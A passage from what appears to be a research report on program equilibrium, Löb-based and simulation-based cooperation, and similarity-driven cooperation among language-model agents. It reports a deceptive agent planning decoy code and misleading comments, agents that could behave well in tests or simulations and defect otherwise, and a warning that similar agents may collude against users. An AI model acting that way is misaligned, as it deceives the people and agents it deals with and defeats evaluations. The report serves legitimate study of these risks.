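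FairBot can't be exploited as long as its axioms prove only true statements, because they then can't prove that a defector will cooperate. The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as if neither could find a proof.

Both searches succeed because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\Box p$ mean that $p$ has a proof. Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove $\Box p \to p$ ("if $p$ has a proof, then $p$ is true"), then they also prove $p$. A set of axioms usually can't prove this condition about itself. If it proved the condition for $1 = 2$, for example, it would also prove that $1 = 2$.

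The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself and amounts to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $p$". Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Then the axioms prove "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $p$", and they also prove that $\psi$ has a proof, so they prove $p$. By the condition of the theorem, $p$ is then true. So if $\psi$ has a proof, then $p$, which is what $\psi$ amounts to. This argument can be carried out within the axioms, so $\psi$ has a proof, and therefore so does $p$.

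Now let $a$ be the statement that A cooperates with B, and $b$ the statement that B cooperates with A. The axioms can prove each of these steps:

1. From the two programs' code, $\Box b \to a$ and $\Box a \to b$.
2. If $a$ and $b$ both have proofs, then both are true.
3. A proof of "$a$ and $b$" provides a proof of each.
4. Therefore $\Box(a \wedge b) \to (a \wedge b)$.

By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

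Two FairBots cooperate because the theorem favours whichever action a proof triggers. Two programs of a seemingly more generous kind, which cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, defect against each other because the same argument now produces proofs of defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also showed what happens when the generous program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, while the generous program cooperates and gets −1.

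FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator.

### Cooperation by simulation

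Another way to find out what B will do is to run B's program. If B's program also starts by running A's, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simple program that avoids this. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each run has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being the last, so the chain ends after an average of $1/\varepsilon$ runs. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

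Suppose B cooperates with this program with probability $q$. The program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$, and B's expected payoff is

$$3\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\big) - q = 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)q.$$

This rises with $q$ if $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3, so B does best by always cooperating. The calculation assumes that B behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If B can tell the difference, it can cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and get a payoff of 3.

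Simulation has a big practical advantage over proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but an agent can still run the network. However, the simple version can fail with three or more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the simulations may never end.

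Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. Simulating programs can then reach essentially all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without the shared sequence, they cannot reach some of those outcomes.

Agents that use different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, and FairBot can prove this, so Löb's theorem applies as before. PrudentBot can also cooperate with both if it accepts a high enough probability, instead of certainty, that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. The copy-checker defects against all of these programs.

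### A probability instead of the code

All of these results assume that each agent sees the other's whole program. More often, A might know only which company built B, or how B answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving A's program a probability distribution over the programs B might be running. A rule $\tau$ determines this belief from B's actual program. With full transparency, the belief puts probability 1 on the right program. With no transparency, A gets the same belief whatever B submits. (In a related approach, agents see only a score for how similar their programs are.)

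To use such a belief, A's program works out separately whether it would cooperate with each candidate for B. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least $\alpha$, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution parameter.

Suppose A runs FairBot with $\alpha = 0.7$ and believes that B is FairBot with probability 60 per cent, a constant cooperator with probability 20 per cent and a constant defector with probability 20 per cent. A therefore gives an 80 per cent probability to B cooperating, which is above $\alpha$, so A cooperates. If B is the constant defector, A gets −1. FairBot can therefore be exploited when it has only a partial view of its opponent.

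### Changes that the other agent can't see

More information about B's program doesn't necessarily help A, because B may be able to change its behaviour without changing anything that A sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that an agent has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, it could submit another program that

- gives the other agent exactly the same belief as the original program, and
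- takes that action when it receives that belief.

If both agents have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither agent randomizes over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, take any pure program equilibrium. Let $y$ be B's action in it, and let $x$ be a best response to $y$ for A in the ordinary game. A could switch to a program that looks the same to B but plays $x$. B's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play $y$. Since A can't gain by switching in equilibrium, A's original action must already be as good as $x$ against $y$. The same argument applies to B, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium is also a program equilibrium, in which each program ignores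 its input and always plays its equilibrium action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if even one agent has undetectable deviations, both agents defect in every pure equilibrium. Suppose A has them. The argument shows that A defects in every pure equilibrium. B would then get −1 by cooperating but at least 0 by submitting a constant defector, so B defects too. A would do better if it could show B that it has no hidden way to defect.

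For example, if B knows A only from its answers to a fixed set of test questions, A can behave well on those questions and do anything elsewhere. More questions of the same kind help only if A can't tell the real situation from one of them. The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which the agents choose their programs at random, and it leaves open how much cooperation is possible when an agent can make some changes undetected but not others.

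### Eight programs with full and partial access

To see which equilibria actually arise, Duclaux and colleagues worked out every pairing of eight programs with the payoffs used here. The library includes a constant cooperator, a constant defector, and a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a set length. Another member is a one-round tit for tat, which cooperates with programs that cooperate with the constant cooperator. With full access, the equilibria fall into three groups:

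| Equilibria | Programs used | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | FairBot, alone or mixed with the constant cooperator, the one-round tit for tat, or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | Constant cooperator (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | Constant defector, alone or mixed with OBot | 0% | 0 |

OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both the constant cooperator and the constant defector. EBot defects against programs that cooperate with the constant defector, and cooperates with most others.

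In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each agent submits FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9, because the other two programs can be exploited. A constant defector gets 3 against the constant cooperator and 0 against the others, so it would earn more than 2 on average if the constant cooperator's probability were above 2/3. OBot gets 3 against the one-round tit for tat, which limits that program's probability in the same way. If the constant cooperator's probability is 2/3, the one-round tit for tat can have at most 2/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for FairBot.

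Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 populations, each with a different random starting mix, ended in full cooperation. When the library also included two programs designed to defect against particular opponents, 97.5 per cent of populations ended in full cooperation.

The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In one, DBot, another program in the library, cooperates with FairBot because FairBot defects against the constant defector. To prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot must prove that one of its own searches would fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the length limit. The results above are for the case where it doesn't. If it does, the three groups remain, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and about 96 per cent of populations reach full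 cooperation.

With partial access, the researchers varied how much each program learns about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 48 per cent means a signal worth about 1.4 bits. If B's program is $\pi$, A's belief gives each candidate $\pi'$ a probability proportional to $e^{-d(\pi,\pi')/T}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two programs and a larger $T$ makes the belief vaguer. In one version, $d$ counts the opponents against which the two programs act differently. In the other, it measures how different their code is. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

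| Caution (α) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs based on behaviour | 14% | 29% | 44% | 48% | 66% | 100% |
| Beliefs based on code | 7% | 20% | 37% | 57% | 79% | 100% |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both agents cooperated only about a fifth of the time. More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that require certainty need complete transparency.

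Cooperation fails below the thresholds because the programs react only when the total probability crosses $\alpha$. The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain this failure, since at any transparency above zero each of the eight programs gives the other agent a different belief, so none can replace another undetected. If A learns nothing, its belief is spread evenly over the eight programs. FairBot would cooperate with only three of them, or 37.5 per cent, so it defects at every level of caution in the table. A program given the rule $\tau$ could identify its opponent exactly from its belief, and might cooperate at much lower transparency.

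The exact thresholds depend on the caution rule, the choice of eight programs, and the assumption about proof lengths, so we can learn little from them about other agents. If the assumption about proof lengths is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold at the higher levels of caution. The library also has no program built to resemble FairBot but defect, which is the obvious program for a dishonest opponent to write.

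### Language models that write the programs

Language models can now write and read programs of this kind, so researchers can test the theory with agents that nobody designed for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models can predict what a program will do. They showed twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the experimenters removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent after they also replaced all other names with random strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. But the question is easy, since a model can answer it without distinguishing tit for tat from unconditional cooperation.

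In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in ten-round games. After each game, each agent saw the other's program and wrote a new one, for ten games in all. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead the opponent where that would help. The experimenters ran each pairing ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

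Cooperative, deceptive and plain score-maximising agents all generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. The deceptive and score-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation where successful kinds of agent became more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the score-maximisers always took over.

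One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in the coin game and to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it wrote contained neither, so the prediction step was visible. The program also predicted moves using a rule the agent had inferred from the opponent's previous program, not the opponent's current code, so the predictions would fail if the opponent had changed its rule.

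The programs did most of their code reading in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. Ten rounds are enough for ordinary reciprocity to work, so the experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium.

A smaller experiment has the same problem. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote programs that were supposed to judge the opponent by analysing its code, and then played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. They cooperated in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation, but in only about 39 per cent of all other moves. Tit for tat could produce a similar pattern, and the prompt suggested it as a fallback for programs that couldn't reach a conclusion from the code. A single-round game would show much more clearly whether the programs can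 cooperate by reading each other's code.

### Conditions for relying on what an agent reads

The program that A reads must be the one that B runs. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this, but two companies' agents on separate machines have no such guarantee. B could show A a copy of FairBot but run a program that always defects, or replace its program after A has read it. A could not detect either deviation, so mutual defection would again be the only pure equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could avoid this by letting a third party run both programs, or by using hardware that certifies which program it is running.

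An agent must also have enough computing power to analyse the other's program. Two FairBots with a limit on proof length cooperate if the limit is high enough, but nobody knows how high that is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem, because without an answer the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not how much computation it would take. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs' proof searches would find rather than running the searches, which would have taken far too long. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The 78 pairings of twelve very short programs took about 20,000 lines of computer-checked proof, on top of about 119,000 lines of groundwork. AI may make such proofs much easier to produce, but real agents are vastly more complicated than these programs.

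The loss from running simulations is easier to estimate. Suppose each program run reduces the payoff by 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a decision takes ten runs on average, which uses up 0.5 of the 2 that cooperation earns. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 reduces this to two runs and a loss of 0.1. But a constant defector would then earn 1.5 on average instead of 0.3, which leaves a much smaller margin if the payoffs turn out to be slightly different.

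If reading uses any resources, each agent also has a reason to skip it. If A runs FairBot or the simulating program, B can submit a constant cooperator, which gets 2 without reading anything. But if A expects B to do this, A does better by submitting a constant defector. PrudentBot removes B's reason to skip reading by defecting against unconditional cooperators, though it has to find two proofs instead of one.

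If agent A can't finish reading agent B's program in time, it still has to estimate what B will do. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and updates those probabilities as proofs come in. A could use it to estimate the probability that B will cooperate, even if A has B's complete code.

When A can see only part of B's program, how much A gains from reading that part depends on what it controls. If the visible code holds A's payment until B has delivered, A can rely on the payment being held whatever the hidden code outputs. If the visible code only passes on the hidden code's output, A should deal with B as if it had read nothing.

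## When agents know only that they are similar

An agent that can't read another agent's program may still know that the two are alike. Many AI assistants run on the same base model, the general-purpose network that developers adapt for particular jobs, and rival developers train their models on much the same text. If A and B share a base model, A can predict what B will do by working out what it would do in B's position. A needs no record of B's behaviour, so this works even for situations that B has never faced.

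In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents can also become alike by separately finding the same solution to the same problem. They argue that A should take seriously the possibility that B is a copy, because that possibility is simple to describe. If each program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two different programs take 2,000 bits, while two copies take little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives two copies of a program a far higher probability than any particular pair of different programs. But there are far more pairs of different programs than pairs of copies, so simplicity alone doesn't show that B is probably a copy.

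When A predicts B's action from their similarity, the prediction depends on what A itself is about to do, so it can change each time A changes its mind. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should take this dependence into account when it chooses.

### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose A and B are exact copies and both know it. They play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report, in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 3.

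Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Let $q_C$ be the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, and $q_D$ the probability that B cooperates if A defects. Cooperating is then worth $3q_C - 1$ to A and defecting is worth $3q_D$, so A should cooperate if

$$q_C - q_D > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For exact copies that always choose alike, $q_C$ is 1 and $q_D$ is 0, so A cooperates and gets 2.

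Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. A's choice has no effect on B's, so A must use the same probability of B cooperating for both actions. Defecting then earns A 1 more than cooperating, as usual, so A defects no matter how similar B is.

Defenders of the causal theory say that B may already have chosen, and that a friend of A's who could see B's choice would tell A to defect, whatever the choice was. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that two copies who reason like this get 0 each, while two who reason evidentially get 2 each. The causal side answers that the second pair does better only because each agent has a cooperative partner, and that either agent could have got 3 by defecting. The evidential side denies that either could have got 3, because exact copies make the same choice.

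This is the dispute over Newcomb's problem again, with B's choice in place of the being's prediction. Experiments can't settle it, because both sides agree about how much each pair will earn.

### When similar agents decide separately

Even an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if $q_C - q_D$ is large enough, and for agents that are merely similar the difference may be close to zero. Two AI systems might both accept evidential decision theory as an ideal but describe the game differently, notice different evidence, or use different reasoning shortcuts. A's decision to cooperate would then be weak evidence about B's. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Za, Panos and Čuhel found, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, that some families of models responded in opposite ways to identical instructions about rationality.

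An agent's knowledge of itself can also weaken the link between its choice and the other agent's. Suppose A and B are copies of a language model that picks its answers partly at random, and each independently cooperates with the same probability $r$. If A initially treats all values of $r$ as equally likely, its own cooperation raises its estimate of $r$. A then estimates a 2/3 chance that B cooperates if A cooperates, and a 1/3 chance if A defects. This difference of 1/3 leaves A indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once A has seen ten of its own past choices in the same situation, the difference falls to 1/13, and A should defect. If A knows $r$ exactly, it learns nothing about B from its own choice.

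An evidential reasoner can reply that A is deciding what $r$ should be, not watching a random process, and that B, reasoning the same way, will settle on the same value. I think this is a good reply for exact copies with identical instructions. It is much weaker for models that share only some training data.

Training can also teach agents to ignore the link between their choices. If an agent sometimes defects at random to see what happens, those defections are unrelated to what its partner does. Defecting will then seem better than cooperating, so the agent learns to defect.

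### A noisy measure of difference

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the philosophical dispute by asking what the agents' owners should do. Each owner submits a policy. Before choosing an action, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. In practice, a trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. An owner who changes a policy also changes the number that the other policy receives, so the owners' choices have ordinary causal effects, and causal and evidential reasoners can agree about them.

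In the simplest example, each policy consists of a threshold, $\theta$, and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that. The number is

$$|\theta_A - \theta_B| + Z,$$

where $Z$ is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 2. Suppose A's owner lowers A's threshold to 0.8 so that A will defect more. The policies now differ by 0.2, so A cooperates only if its noise is below 0.6, while B cooperates if its noise is below 0.8. A's expected payoff is $3 \times 0.8 - 0.6 = 1.8$, down from 2. In general, lowering the threshold by $d$ (up to 1/2) makes A cooperate $2d$ less often and B cooperate $d$ less often. A gains $2d$ by cooperating less but loses $3d$ because B cooperates less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because A already cooperates every time and B would cooperate less. It is therefore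 a Nash equilibrium for both owners to set their thresholds to 1.

Full cooperation is an equilibrium here because cooperating gives the other agent at least twice what the cooperator gives up. If it gave the other agent only 1.5, A's owner would gain by lowering the threshold. Even with the payoffs used here, there are many other equilibria. If both thresholds are 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time and gets 1, and neither owner can gain by changing. Both agents always defecting is also an equilibrium.

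The kind of noise also matters. If it follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other agent exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the two thresholds must be equal and no higher than the value at which the curve peaks. The agents then cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a result showing that many outcomes can be equilibria. For any strategies that give each player at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium. The measure can simply be 0 if both players use the chosen policies and 1 if either doesn't. Each chosen policy plays its intended strategy when the measure is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1.

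This covers the same outcomes as letting the agents read each other's whole programs, including very unequal outcomes. But under the measure used in the proof, two quite different policies can count as identical, so it hardly measures similarity. With a more natural measure, outcomes are fairer under certain conditions. Suppose the game is symmetric, each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff (as in this Prisoner's Dilemma), no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does, and two further technical conditions hold. Then both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. If their payoffs differed, the player with less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

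These results depend on a similarity measure that reflects relevant changes to the agents. If A's owner can make A defect without changing the measured similarity, B can't respond, and cooperation breaks down as it did with undetectable changes to programs.

The researchers tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a version of the game where cooperating means closely matching a complicated function. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs, two networks started at random and took turns improving their responses to each other, and every run ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. Partial cooperation was the outcome in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after the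 practice stage but soon lost some of that cooperation, so the equilibrium can be learned but is not very stable under this kind of training.

### Beliefs about actions an agent never takes

An owner can work out how a new policy would change the measure, but an agent in the middle of a game has to judge what its choice implies about the other agent. Meulemans and colleagues' agents do this by predicting their own actions together with everyone else's. The resulting equilibria depend on what each agent believes would happen if it took an action it never takes.

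In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions imply about other agents. Those beliefs must also match what happens. Suppose A and B both always cooperate. A never defects, so there is no record of what B does when A defects, and calculating the probability of B's response to defection from A's beliefs would mean dividing zero by zero.

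Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap by taking a limit. Suppose A thinks that both agents cooperate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. Then

$$P(\text{B defects} \mid \text{A defects}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 1,$$

and this stays true as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. A expects 0 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates. If B has similar beliefs, mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium. But suppose A instead thinks that each agent defects by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other. A then expects almost 3 from defecting, so it defects.

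As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, both sets of beliefs predict constant cooperation, so we can't tell from a record of constant cooperation which is right. An embedded equilibrium is more demanding than a subjective embedded equilibrium because the agents must judge untried actions by a shared probability distribution over the ways their policies could be related. Genetic kinship might determine this distribution, or a designer's rule that all the agents run the same policy. Someone still has to supply the distribution, and whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on it.

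Similar agents may also have to discover that they are similar. In another of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy. If the other isn't a copy, its policy is an independent draw from the same prior. With the payoffs used here, $q_C - q_D$ equals the current probability that B is a copy, so A cooperates once that probability exceeds 1/3.

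Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 per cent, and a policy drawn from the prior has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents start by defecting, and each matching move makes it more likely that they are copies:

| Matching rounds so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that B is a copy | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% |
| A's next move | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

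B makes the same calculation, so both switch to cooperation in round five and keep cooperating. If the prior instead gives a probability of one half to policies that always defect against a defector, matching defections are only weak evidence that the other agent is a copy. The probability of a copy never rises above about 10 per cent, and the same two agents defect forever. Whether they cooperate depends on a prior that neither can check beforehand.

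### Similarity as a single number

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas (2015)* treats cooperation between symmetric players and ordinary Nash play as two extremes, with Nash play for agents that aren't similar enough. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for the cases in between. Let $b$ be the probability, in A's view, that if A switches to another strategy, B switches too. In a symmetric two-player game, both agents playing $s$ is a $b$-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative $s'$,

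$$u(s, s) \ge u\big(s',\; b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\big).$$

Here $u$ is an agent's payoff, with its own strategy as the first argument and the other agent's as the second. With $b = 0$, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. With $b = 1$, both agents must play a strategy that gives them the highest payoff when both play it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, suppose both agents cooperate and A considers defecting. With probability $b$, B defects too and A gets 0. Otherwise B keeps cooperating and A gets 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if

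$$2 \ge 3(1-b), \quad\text{or}\quad b \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If both agents defect and A considers cooperating, A expects a payoff of $2b - (1-b) = 3b - 1$, so mutual defection is stable only if $b$ is at most 1/3. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when $b$ is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when $b$ is below 1/3.

An agent that cared about its partner would cooperate if it gave the partner's payoff a weight above 1/3, which is the same threshold. An indifferent agent that thinks it is facing a near copy can therefore look benevolent. A could tell the difference by watching how B treats an agent that B regards as unlike itself.

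In the stag hunt used earlier (4 each for hunting the stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, 3 for hunting the hare), hunting the stag together is stable at every $b$. Hunting hares is stable for both agents only if $b$ is at most 3/4. So similarity can remove the bad equilibrium as well as make a good one possible.

With two players, an agent's payoff in a $b$-similarity equilibrium is within $R(1-b)$ of the best it could get if both used the same strategy, where $R$ is the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $R$ is 4, so a $b$ of 0.95 guarantees at least 1.8. The guarantee weakens quickly with more players. If an agent has ten partners and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of switching strategy with it, the chance that all ten switch is 60 per cent.

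Some games have no $b$-similarity equilibrium at values of $b$ between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues also present the idea mainly as a description of how language models behave, because a causal decision theorist would reject it as a standard of rationality.

### How language models respond to a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to their own, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten answers from each model at each percentage. Each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. With these payoffs, the theory predicts a switch to cooperation at $b = 1/2$.

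| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Always defects at 0%, reaches full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates in up to 70% of answers at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Randomizes | Randomizes throughout, with slowly rising cooperation |

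The second column matches the results of *CoopEval*, which compares ways to get language models to cooperate. Recent models in that study consistently defected in single-round dilemmas.

Judging by their written reasoning, most of the models that cooperated did so to raise their own payoffs. They often treated the score as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent's choice as separate from its own. An agent can know that another will make the same choice as it does without knowing what that choice will be. In one answer at a score of 100 per cent, Claude reasoned that defecting was the dominant action, so an identical agent would see this too and defect. Two such agents would predict each other perfectly and get the worse shared outcome.

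The models also responded to the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. When the researchers raised the value of mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, which lowers the predicted threshold to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. In the original game, Gemini switched sharply to cooperation at about 50 per cent when its reasoning effort was set to high. This is good evidence that some of the models calculate expected payoffs rather than just responding to a friendly word.

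The wording still mattered. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage different instead of similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. One reason to expect such inconsistency is that a similarity score can mean several things. Suppose a score of 60 per cent means that B copies A's choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise chooses independently. Then $q_C - q_D$ is 0.6, which is above the 1/2 needed with these payoffs, so A should cooperate. But if it means that B makes the same choice with probability 0.6 and the opposite choice otherwise, the difference is only $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and A should defect. With this second meaning, A should cooperate only if the score is above 75 per cent. In a few answers, the models assumed the second meaning.

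In another experiment, the researchers told the models where the scores supposedly came from. Some were said to come from comparing sequences of die rolls and coin tosses that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent. Agreement between such sequences is not evidence of how either agent makes decisions. Gemini and Claude still responded much as they did to scores from real tests. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent.

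The score can therefore influence these models even if it doesn't measure similarity, and anyone who controls it could make them cooperate with an agent that always defects. If two models both respond to the same meaningless number, their choices will match, but a partner that knows how they respond can defect and take the higher payoff. Before acting on a score, an agent should find out who calculated it and whether it has predicted matching choices in similar games.

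Scores based on real behaviour have problems too. Kundu and colleagues compared models' answers on four existing tests and used the share of identical answers as the score. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score came from moral questions, but only 1.02, barely better than mutual defection, when it came from the very hard academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Neither test measures what the agents need to know. The share of identical answers can also be high by chance. If two unrelated agents each defect in 90 per cent of games at random, they make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, although $q_C - q_D$ is zero. A better score would at least subtract the agreement expected by chance, as Kundu and colleagues did for some of their other tests.

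The models cooperated more consistently when they judged similarity themselves, but not because their judgments were more accurate. When a model saw another's answers and reasoning, its rating depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models rated each other as far more similar than their answers were, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

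The tests also left out the largest models. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. Larger models may therefore cooperate more with their copies than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Similarity inferred from behaviour

Agents may be able to judge how similar they are without being given a score. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The paper explains this with the theory of embedded agents. An agent infers from behaviour whether its partner is similar, and while planning it treats its own decision to cooperate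 as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw either the full history of their games with each other or records of how each had played against the same set of other characters. The second set-up gives better evidence for the theory because the agents have no shared history. Agents with a long shared history may cooperate simply because each fears retaliation. But a record still shows much more than similarity, including whether the partner tends to cooperate. A better test would compare a partner that plays like the agent with one that cooperates just as often but in different situations.

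Za and colleagues separated similarity of behaviour from identity in a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy of themselves. Their apparent preference for their own kind was a response to the expected match. This fits evidential reasoning well, and it means that telling a model its partner is a copy may have little effect unless the model expects the copy to choose as it does.

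*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 276 pairs of language models in eight games. Pairs whose networks represented information more similarly cooperated more, even after the researchers accounted for differences in size and performance. The link was strongest in the networks' early layers, which led the researchers to suggest that cooperation depends on how far two models share an understanding of words and meanings. If so, similar models may cooperate partly because they understand each other better, whether or not they reason about being alike.

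The similar pairs also produced less novel and creative results, so choosing partners for their similarity can make a team worse at some tasks. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties, and that many similar agents may fail in the same way at once, for example in financial markets.

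## Noticing a wrong model and choosing safely

Agent A can use any of these methods and still end up with the wrong model of agent B. Some wrong models predict badly, which lets A detect the error, but others can predict every move B makes correctly. This can happen because A acts on its model, and its actions determine which parts of B's behaviour it sees.

### A false belief that fits the record

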